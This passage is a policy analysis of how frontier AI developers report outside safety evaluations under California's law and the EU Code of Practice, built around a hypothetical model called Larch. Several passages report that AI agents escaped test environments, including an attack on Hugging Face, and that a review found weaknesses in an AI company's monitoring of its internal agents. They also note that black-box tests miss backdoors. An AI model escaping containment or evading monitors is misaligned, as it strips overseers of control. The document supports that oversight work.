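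Suppose the firm also earns $2 million by selling training environments to the same developer. These are simulated tasks used to train a model by reinforcement learning. A report that disclosed only the $300,000 fee would leave out most of what the developer pays the firm. The sales could also affect the test results. If the environments resemble the firm's tests, Larch will have trained on similar tasks, so a test of whether it refuses harmful requests could make it look safer than it is.

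Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and other services, such as consulting. The case seems even stronger when an evaluator also sells training environments, because it would be testing the effects of its own product.

A non-profit that receives free model credits can truthfully say that it charged no fee. Credits used only for the test are little more than the access any evaluator needs, but credits that the non-profit can also use for its other research are closer to a grant.

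But the need for future access may put greater pressure on a non-profit. METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, works with developers on evaluations and incident investigations. An organisation that does such work needs developers to keep cooperating, even if it never takes their money.

### Governments, individual experts and uninvited testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release. In its post *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute treats this work as third-party evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes have found safety problems in their testing that developers addressed before release.

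Public funding frees these institutes from financial dependence on developers but does not protect them from political pressure. A government may buy a developer's products or want its national AI industry to succeed, and it may keep findings secret for security reasons. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence. The EU definition does not cover political influence, because it concerns only dependence on the developer.

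Individual experts raise a different difficulty because they may have little control over the evaluation. Suppose Larch's developer pays ten virologists by the hour to see whether the model would help them make a pathogen. They have university jobs, so they depend less on the developer's money than the security firm does. But the developer writes the tasks, keeps the transcripts and draws the conclusions, and a non-disclosure agreement prevents the virologists from commenting.

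These experts supplied data for a first-party evaluation. If the developer wrote in its transparency report that "ten third-party experts evaluated Larch", readers might think ten experts had independently judged the risk, when only the developer had.

People who test Larch after release without permission have the most freedom but the least protection. Bommasani and colleagues say companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for independent evaluation in the public interest.

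Their findings come too late for that model's transparency report, although the developer could use them when it assesses the next model. A transparency report is therefore least likely to mention the evaluators who best fit the California Report's definition. These evaluators are also not always disinterested. For example, a rival company's staff could test Larch with no tie to its developer and still hope that it fails.

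### Standards that evaluators have adopted

Some evaluators have agreed on rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that hosted the forum's launch, promised a new standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1, in its notice *AI Evaluator Forum*.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also protects evaluators' freedom to decide what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour they are testing for, and what counts as success or failure. In 2026 the forum set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a developer with access to non-public information.

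SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says that in every model assessment it follows principles that expand on AEF-1, and cites its pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest example. Readers can compare an evaluator's conduct with a public commitment like this, but they still depend on the evaluator to report its own conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an oversight body to check auditors' work.

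Their paper also covers personal conflicts of interest. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review and requiring the rest of the team to disclose theirs. It recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's leadership.

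Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews so that they do not grow too close to a developer's staff. However, each new team then has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations would benefit from greater demand for outside assessment, although the proposed rules would limit whom they could hire and how they could earn money.

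### Should the definition be strict or loose?

The main argument for a strict definition is that the term "third-party" makes a report more credible. Bommasani and colleagues warn that readers may take pre-release evaluations as assurances of safety. Under a loose definition, a developer could hire a firm, choose its questions and forbid it to publish, then list it beside a government institute as if the two were equivalent. Brundage and colleagues add that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

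Defenders of a looser definition can argue that a strict one would exclude too many qualified people. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. A developer might also stop hiring outside testers if it could no longer mention them in the third-party evaluation section of its transparency report.

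The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes third-party assessment broadly, saying that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise the developer lacks. A paid specialist could do all three. For example, a virologist who finds a real flaw in a test has improved it, regardless of who paid for the work.

Some subjects also require secrecy. Brundage and colleagues note that in biosecurity even the test questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish. If the definition of a third-party evaluator required complete freedom to publish, it would exclude responsible evaluators in the fields where they are most needed.

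These are good reasons to use evaluators with ties to a developer, but not to conceal those ties. Brundage and colleagues would allow departures from the usual independence rules if the people responsible justify and prominently disclose them. An evaluator can also keep a dangerous protocol secret while telling the public who paid for the test and whether the evaluator agrees with the developer's conclusion.

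Funding is harder to fix. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator paid from this fund would have less reason to please any one company. But if the companies controlled the fund, evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole, so someone else would need to decide who received the money.

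A loose definition of "third-party", combined with disclosure of the evaluator's ties, seems the better choice for a transparency report. California's law probably already uses a loose definition, but it does not expressly require that disclosure. Unless a report says more, readers should therefore take "third-party" to mean only that the evaluator is a separate organisation or person. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not name their evaluators, in which case readers cannot check even that the evaluator is separate.

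## How the extent of an evaluator's involvement can be stated

After deciding whom to count as a third-party evaluator, a large frontier developer has to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". California's law does not specify what they should be involved in, how to measure the extent, or how much is enough.

### Reporting that nobody was involved

Suppose the report on Larch says, "We used no third-party evaluators." This appears to satisfy the law, because zero counts as an extent and the statute, in AGORA's copy, sets no minimum. Omitting the subject would not satisfy it, so a developer that does all its own testing must say so publicly by the day of release.

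The legislature removed mandatory outside audits from the bill, so it probably did not mean to keep a duty to use outside testers without saying so. The contrary reading relies on the requirement that a developer's framework describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". One could argue that a company that never uses third parties has no approach to describe, but a company that explains in its framework why it does all its own testing has arguably described one.

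A developer that firmly promises third-party evaluation in its framework breaks the framework if it skips that evaluation, as it would by skipping any other assessment it had promised. Suppose Larch's developer has promised to have an outside firm repeat the network test before every release. It runs out of time, releases Larch anyway, and accurately reports that it used no third-party evaluators. That report is evidence that the developer broke its framework. If the developer also claimed to have followed its framework in full, it would risk breaching the ban on false statements about compliance.

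Leading developers have made only qualified promises of external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". Under OpenAI's wording, a company could ask one firm, learn that it was busy for a month, and release the model without breaking its promise. California does not require companies to explain why they used no evaluators, so readers could not distinguish that company from one that asked nobody.

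If outside evaluators took part, a useful account of their involvement would state which risks they examined, which model version they tested and with what safeguards, how deep their access was, and how much time and computing they had. It would also state what the developer withheld, who approved publication, and whether the findings reached the people who decided on release.

### What the outsiders tested

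An evaluator may examine only a small part of what a transparency report covers. If one firm tests Larch's hacking ability and no outsider looks at biological weapons, the developer can still truthfully write, "Third-party evaluators contributed to our assessments." Readers may then assume that an outsider also checked the biological assessment. To prevent this, the report could name the risks that each evaluator examined and those that none did. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's guidance for evaluators, recommends sharing enough about the context of a measurement for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

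The model version and its safeguards also affect what a test measures. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), developers usually assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards in separate stages under their frameworks, and outsiders can help with either. Suppose an outside firm tests the commercial version of Larch, with its filters on, and gets useful help with 3 of 200 attacks. That 1.5% mostly measures how well the filters blocked those particular requests. If the report doesn't mention the filters, the result looks like independent evidence that Larch knows little about hacking.

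### Access, time and withheld information

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing an evaluator's access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and permission to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal activity and more freedom in retraining it. The levels also cover how much time the evaluator has and what information the developer shares.

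| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including earlier versions, versions without refusal training, and the option to turn filters off | Adds further training, sampling settings and output probabilities | Adds full access to internal activity and filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and assertions about internal tests | Adds internal test methods and deployment settings | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, and detailed contents of the training data |
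| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels are the paper's interpretation of what the EU Code means by "appropriate" access. They are based on public information, so they may not match what developers provide in private. The paper describes Level 2 access as clearly feasible for developers, but as of January 2026 its researchers knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access or white-box access to a closed model.

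Depth of access matters most when an evaluator reports finding nothing. Suppose Larch gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). With access to the output probabilities, the evaluator could read the 2% directly. Black-box tests are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If a report says "outside experts found no backdoors" without giving their level of access, readers may trust that result far too much.

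A single level can also hide large differences, because a developer may be generous with one kind of access and strict with another. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too little time to meet even Level 1, whatever other access they had. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for a short period, but extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them.

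Leaving out computing limits can also mislead readers. In the developer's own test of Larch, nine attempts hit the limit of 2 million tokens. If the outside firm had only 200,000 tokens per attempt, its attempts might have ended before Larch reached the machines where it did best. A report that mentioned both sets of failures but neither limit would seem to offer independent confirmation of the developer's result, even though the outside firm's test was weaker.

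Developers also choose how much to tell evaluators about the developers' internal results. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gives an evaluator some context but no way to check the claim. Larch's developer might know that the model scores higher with a particular software tool, yet give the outside firm neither the tool nor the result. The firm could then report a low score without knowing that a better test existed. Stating that the developer withheld its tools and internal results would at least warn readers of this possibility.

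### Audit Cards

The access levels do not cover who chose the evaluators, who paid them or who checked their work. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a broader checklist, which they developed from 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with experts. A developer could add the information to a system card or publish it separately. The checklist has six groups:

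1. *Who:* the auditors' expertise and background.
2. *What:* the version, scope and purpose of the evaluation, any plans to repeat it, and what would make it out of date.
3. *How:* the method, why it measures the risk, and how to interpret the scores.
4. *Access and resources:* access to the system and documents, time, staff, money and computing power.
5. *Integrity:* how the developer chose the auditors, their conflicts of interest, pay and contract restrictions.
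6. *Review and communication:* who reviewed the work, how readers can submit corrections, and who receives the results.

Throughout, the report should justify its choices, state its assumptions and acknowledge its limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. In each category, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports specified the resources available. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people recruited for comparison with the model. No report described what would make its findings out of date.

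If a developer gave Larch a web browser after an outside test, that last omission would leave readers unsure whether the evaluators thought their conclusions still applied.

Like STREAM, this scoring rewards only complete reporting, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. A developer that used no outside evaluators could likewise say so and give its reason.

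Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist takes time from evaluators who may have little to spare, and that it cannot guarantee true answers. The variety of tests is another difficulty. UK AISI, in notes from a discussion of evaluation practice, says report templates could be useful but asks how flexible they should be. Staufer and colleagues let evaluators judge which questions apply and skip the rest.

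### Who controls publication

Evaluators may do thorough work that the public never sees. The paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues sets out four options for disclosing a review that outsiders carry out inside a developer:

- *No information:* the public does not learn that the review took place.
- *A bare statement:* the public learns the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, but none of the findings.
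- *A summary report:* the evaluators publish the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, without the detailed evidence.
- *A detailed report:* the evaluators add their methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and unanswered questions, and may describe the terms of the review.

Disclosing only that an evaluation took place can falsely reassure readers. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of AI agents it used internally. If Anthropic had announced only that the review took place, readers might have assumed that its monitoring had passed, even though METR had found several previously unknown weaknesses.

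Under an exit clause, the developer can block publication of the findings. In the version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, and four find serious problems. If it blocks three of those four, the public sees seven reports, one of which describes serious problems. The share of reviews that found serious problems then appears to be 14% instead of 40%.

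Disclosing the three blocked reviews would help readers see that some findings were missing, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had hidden a serious problem or objected for some other reason. The clause could also affect the published reports, since evaluators who want the public to see their work have a reason to soften it.

Some developers might refuse a review altogether without an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. Even an unpublished review can lead a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, so the clause may be worth accepting for a first trial. But a developer that cites a review conducted under such a clause as evidence of safety should disclose that it could have blocked publication.

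A right to redact is less damaging if it is narrow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed allowing redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information, but not on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with evaluators controlling the text.

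Readers need to know what each side could remove from a report, as well as who gave final approval. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers disclosed in their report that they could not query the model involved, and they explained how significant the redactions were. METR did not need approval from the four participating developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

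### Whether the findings reached the decision

Two companies that receive the same warning from an outside firm can both truthfully report that outsiders tested their models before release, even if only one acted on the warning. At one company, the people responsible for the release might read it and delay the model for two weeks to add a safeguard. At the other, the testing team might file the warning and the release might go ahead.

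To distinguish them, a report would have to state when the findings arrived, who read them, when the company decided to release the model, and what it changed. Audit Cards cover who will receive the findings but not whether they arrived in time to affect the release decision.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response to an embedded assessment, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. During METR's review at Anthropic, the company fixed one monitoring fault within 24 hours of METR finding it. METR's public report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

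### Reasons for saying less

Security is the most obvious reason to limit disclosure, but the dangers come mainly from giving evaluators access or publishing what they found. The access paper notes that an evaluator could use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and that leaked results from safeguard tests could help attackers. UK AISI also sees a tension between openness about methods and preventing others from reproducing dangerous capabilities. Stating that a firm had ten days and could read output probabilities does not reveal those probabilities or explain how to bypass a filter.

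Companies also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court order that forced the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest contracts that require evaluators to notify the developer of such demands, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment of sensitive material. California's law allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, but the dates of a test and the risks it covered usually don't seem to need that protection.

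The more serious concern is that developers may stop taking part. While reviews are voluntary, a company that might suffer for publishing embarrassing findings can escape attention by refusing to be reviewed. The Frontier Model Forum says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them room to refuse.

Developers can gain public trust by accepting outside scrutiny and showing how they responded, but a company that expects bad results may still not volunteer for review. This is a reasonable argument against demanding full publication of every voluntary review straight away, but a much weaker one against stating a review's terms. Large developers must already report the extent of outside involvement, and they could do so without revealing every finding.

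### A model disclosure

Larch's developer could describe an outside test in one sentence:

> External experts tested the model.

Or it could describe the same test in about 120 words:

> For a fixed fee, Fernhill Security, our only outside evaluator, tested whether Larch could carry out cyberattacks autonomously. From 2 to 13 March, three testers used the version from 27 February, two weeks before training ended, with refusal training removed and filters off. They could read the model's reasoning but not fine-tune it. We limited each attempt to 2 million tokens and withheld our own test results. Larch failed all 60 attempts, but Fernhill thought it might have succeeded with a higher limit. Our release committee received the findings on 16 March, made no changes in response, and approved the release on 19 March. Fernhill can publish its report without our approval. We can redact only security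 details, and Fernhill will say whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

| Part of the extent | In the longer disclosure | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Autonomous cyberattacks; no other outside evaluator | No outsider examined biological weapons or loss of control |
| Version and safeguards | 27 February version, without refusal training or filters | The test measured ability more than safeguards, and the released model may be stronger |
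| Depth of access | Could read the reasoning but not fine-tune | This was black-box access, so further training might have drawn out more ability |
| Time and computing | Ten business days, three testers, 2 million tokens per attempt | The test lasted half the EU Code's usual minimum; even without the token limit, 60 failures could not rule out a success rate of nearly 5% |
| Information withheld | The developer's own test results | Fernhill did not know how far Larch had got in the developer's test |
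| Approval of publication | Fernhill decides; the developer can redact only security details | Readers can compare Fernhill's report with the developer's summary |
| Effect on release | Findings arrived three days before approval; no changes | The committee had the findings before it decided, but little time to investigate the token limit |

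## The European rule of outside evaluation or a stated reason

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit either to have outsiders test their most advanced models or to justify not doing so. The justification goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it. In California, a developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose that but does not have to explain why.

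### The AI Act, the Code and the AI Office

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety, security or fundamental rights could spread across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

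Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluations. The detailed commitments on outside evaluators are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence.

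The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In practice, that chapter applies only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

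The Commission can also run its own evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Private evaluators usually get much less access.

If the Commission hires independent experts for this work, it must consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule them out. But the people with the most experience testing unreleased models are likely to have had one, so the Commission may face the same shortage of experts without recent developer contracts as others who seek outside evaluators.

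### What a Model Report contains

A signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires.

A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must immediately provide an interim report that gives its reasons for releasing the model and describes any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The interim report does not have to include the evaluation results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

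Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The company must describe its safety margin, which allows for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. In California, a company can release a model without publicly explaining any of this.

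Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods. The company must compare the model's results with human scores, where they exist, and across model versions and test settings. A statement that Larch is below the developer's cyberattack threshold would not be enough on its own.

The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Larch attacked the mock network 40 times, and nine of those attempts ended at the token limit. A random sample of five attempts would have about a 74% chance of including at least one of the nine, so the AI Office would probably notice that the limit mattered. The sample would have only a 12.5% chance of including the attempt that got furthest. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring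 the company to add any attempt that materially informs its understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

Under the same measure, the developer describes the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators. It can instead have the outside evaluators send their part of this information directly to the AI Office. The second option seems better, because evaluators who had a short deadline or lacked a tool would tell the AI Office themselves.

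Under Measure 7.4, the developer must include in the file any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow and without taking away the evaluators' control over publication. A confidentiality agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's full report out. The developer would still have to provide the results if they were relevant to the risks, since Measure 7.3 is not limited to tests that the developer ran itself. Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to explain why it chose each evaluator or, if it used none, which exception applied and why.

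Under Measure 7.6, a company must also update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. This could be a new tool, a new use, a serious incident involving a similar model, or a better way of testing. If Larch's developer wanted to add a web browser that materially changed what Larch could do, it would have to reassess the risks and finish the update before offering the browser to customers. California's law might not require a new report in that case.

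For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Under Measure 7.7, the signatory must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's final internal approval.

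### When outsiders have to test a model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to the developer's own. They are part of the full risk assessment that a developer carries out before placing a model on the market and again when a new Model Report is required. The developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

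The requirement applies "with regards to the systemic risk", which most naturally means each risk separately. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fernhill, the imaginary security firm, examined only Larch's hacking ability, so on this reading its test would cover one of the four. Larch's developer would need other evaluators, or a valid exception, for the remaining three.

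One exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment and have a Model Report at the AI Office. The new model must have no materially different route to harm, no more than negligibly higher scores on relevant quick benchmarks, and no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

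This exception is sensible for a small or cheap model that is less capable than its predecessor, and a developer could rarely use it for a new flagship. But the reference model may never have been tested by outsiders, because many models released before July 2025 had no outside test that the Code would recognise. The text also does not clearly prevent a developer from comparing Larch 2 with Larch, then Larch 3 with Larch 2, so small gains could accumulate here too. The best protection against this is that the developer must have no reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased, but this requirement relies heavily on the developer's judgment.

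The other exception applies if the developer tries to find qualified evaluators and fails. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Larch's developer might do this by running a longer test or setting a lower threshold.

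This is stricter than the qualified promises in developers' own frameworks. Asking one busy firm a week before release would not count as an early search. A developer could still make its search more likely to fail by offering a low fee or unattractive contract terms. The Code does not explicitly forbid this, so the AI Office would have to ask what the developer offered.

The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential commercial information they receive. They must also meet the Code's definition of "independent external", but its practical meaning was still open in June 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to give the AI Office their views on independence and qualifications for a workshop planned for July.

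Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the developer's own team. Where appropriate, these include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, the version with the fewest safeguards, and past evaluation results. They also include engineering help to fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, not as a fixed minimum.

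Larch's developer gave Fernhill ten days and withheld its own results. Under the Code, the developer would have to argue that both choices were adequate for a test of autonomous hacking. That seems difficult because Fernhill thought the token limit might have affected the outcome.

The developer also may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and train the next model to do well on them.

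### Testing after release

The Code's strongest protections for evaluators are in Measure 3.5 and concern models already on the market. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also get the model's written reasoning where it is available. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting applicants.

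A signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. For example, it could not sue a university laboratory or close its account over an embarrassing paper. In return, these evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

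That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

These protections would address much of the concern behind the 2024 open letter on a safe harbour for independent researchers. But they appear to cover only people the developer has accepted for access, and they do not expressly extend to evaluators who test a model before release. If Fernhill's contract allowed the developer to block its report, the 30-day limit would not clearly override the contract. Measure 7.4 refers to evaluators keeping control over publication, but only in connection with the documents a developer attaches to its Model Report.

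### What the public can read

The Model Report is not public. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safety and security measures. The measure does not mention outside evaluators. Signatories do not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

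The developer makes the first judgment about what it is necessary to publish. For a powerful new model, the argument for publication is stronger. Outside researchers can find mistakes that a regulator misses, and customers need to know about risks to manage them. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer could argue that publication is hardly ever necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. But if delivery to the AI Office always made publication unnecessary, the measure would have almost no use.

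It is unclear whether any developer has published a document called a summarised Model Report. The Code does not require that title or create a public register, so a system card with the right contents could serve as the summary without being labelled as one. A reader would have to ask the company or the AI Office whether a particular card was the summary.

### An untested model under both systems

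Suppose that no outsider tests Larch before release, and that its developer has signed the Code and is also a large frontier developer under California's law. The developer kept a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. Two firms replied, but one's systems were not secure enough and the other was busy until a month after the planned launch. The developer relied on its own 40 attempts and released Larch on schedule.

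| | California's public | The EU public | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of outside tests | Learns of it from the transparency report | May not learn of it; a public summary need not mention it | Learns of it from the Model Report |
| Reason for the absence | No right to know | No right to know | The search, its outcome and the exception claimed |
| Network test | Summary of the assessment and result, perhaps without a score | High-level description, if publication is necessary | All relevant results, the methods and at least five random attempts |
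| Decision to release | No right to know the reasons | No right to know the reasons | Full justification, safety margin and conditions that would undermine it |

Only the AI Office could question whether the developer searched properly. It might ask why the developer did not wait a month for the second firm. The Code does not expressly require a delay, but the developer would have to explain how it accounted for the missing test when it judged the risk acceptable.

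If the developer never looked for an evaluator, its California report could be identical. In its Model Report, however, it would have to either admit that neither exception applied or invent a search. Inventing one could lead to a fine if the AI Office found out.

Europeans can read the California report online, so they would learn that nobody outside the developer tested Larch. They could not rely on such a report for a model whose developer fell below California's revenue threshold. Californians cannot read the fuller European file. Without disclosing anything dangerous, developers could usually explain in both public documents why they had no outside evaluator. For example, "two firms applied, and neither could start in time" contains no secrets about the model.

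A developer that has not signed the Code must still meet Article 55, but it has made no commitment to write a Model Report or follow Appendix 3.5. The AI Office would have to ask for the relevant information, and the developer could try to show that its internal testing was enough.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

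Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release, and the other about copyright. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to explain how they use outside evaluators.

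Only some developers received the safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The lack of a formal request therefore does not mean the AI Office was satisfied with a company's testing.

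In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement is firmer than the wording of Article 55 and suggests that the Commission may expect outside testing even from companies that have not signed the Code. A company that disagreed could challenge that view in court.

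She also said that the companies had replied to the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It asked how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

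Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, the AI Office may have no report to consult when an unreleased model causes harm.

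The Commission's steps described by Punto Informatico are requests for information, although the outlet calls them an investigation. Such requests do not establish a breach, as Arab48 notes. In November, Virkkunen described them as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow.

The AI Office will need enough specialists to use what it receives. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission then announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to an Associated Press story on KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself instead of relying only on developers' statements.

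## What developers' reports in 2026 say about outside evaluators

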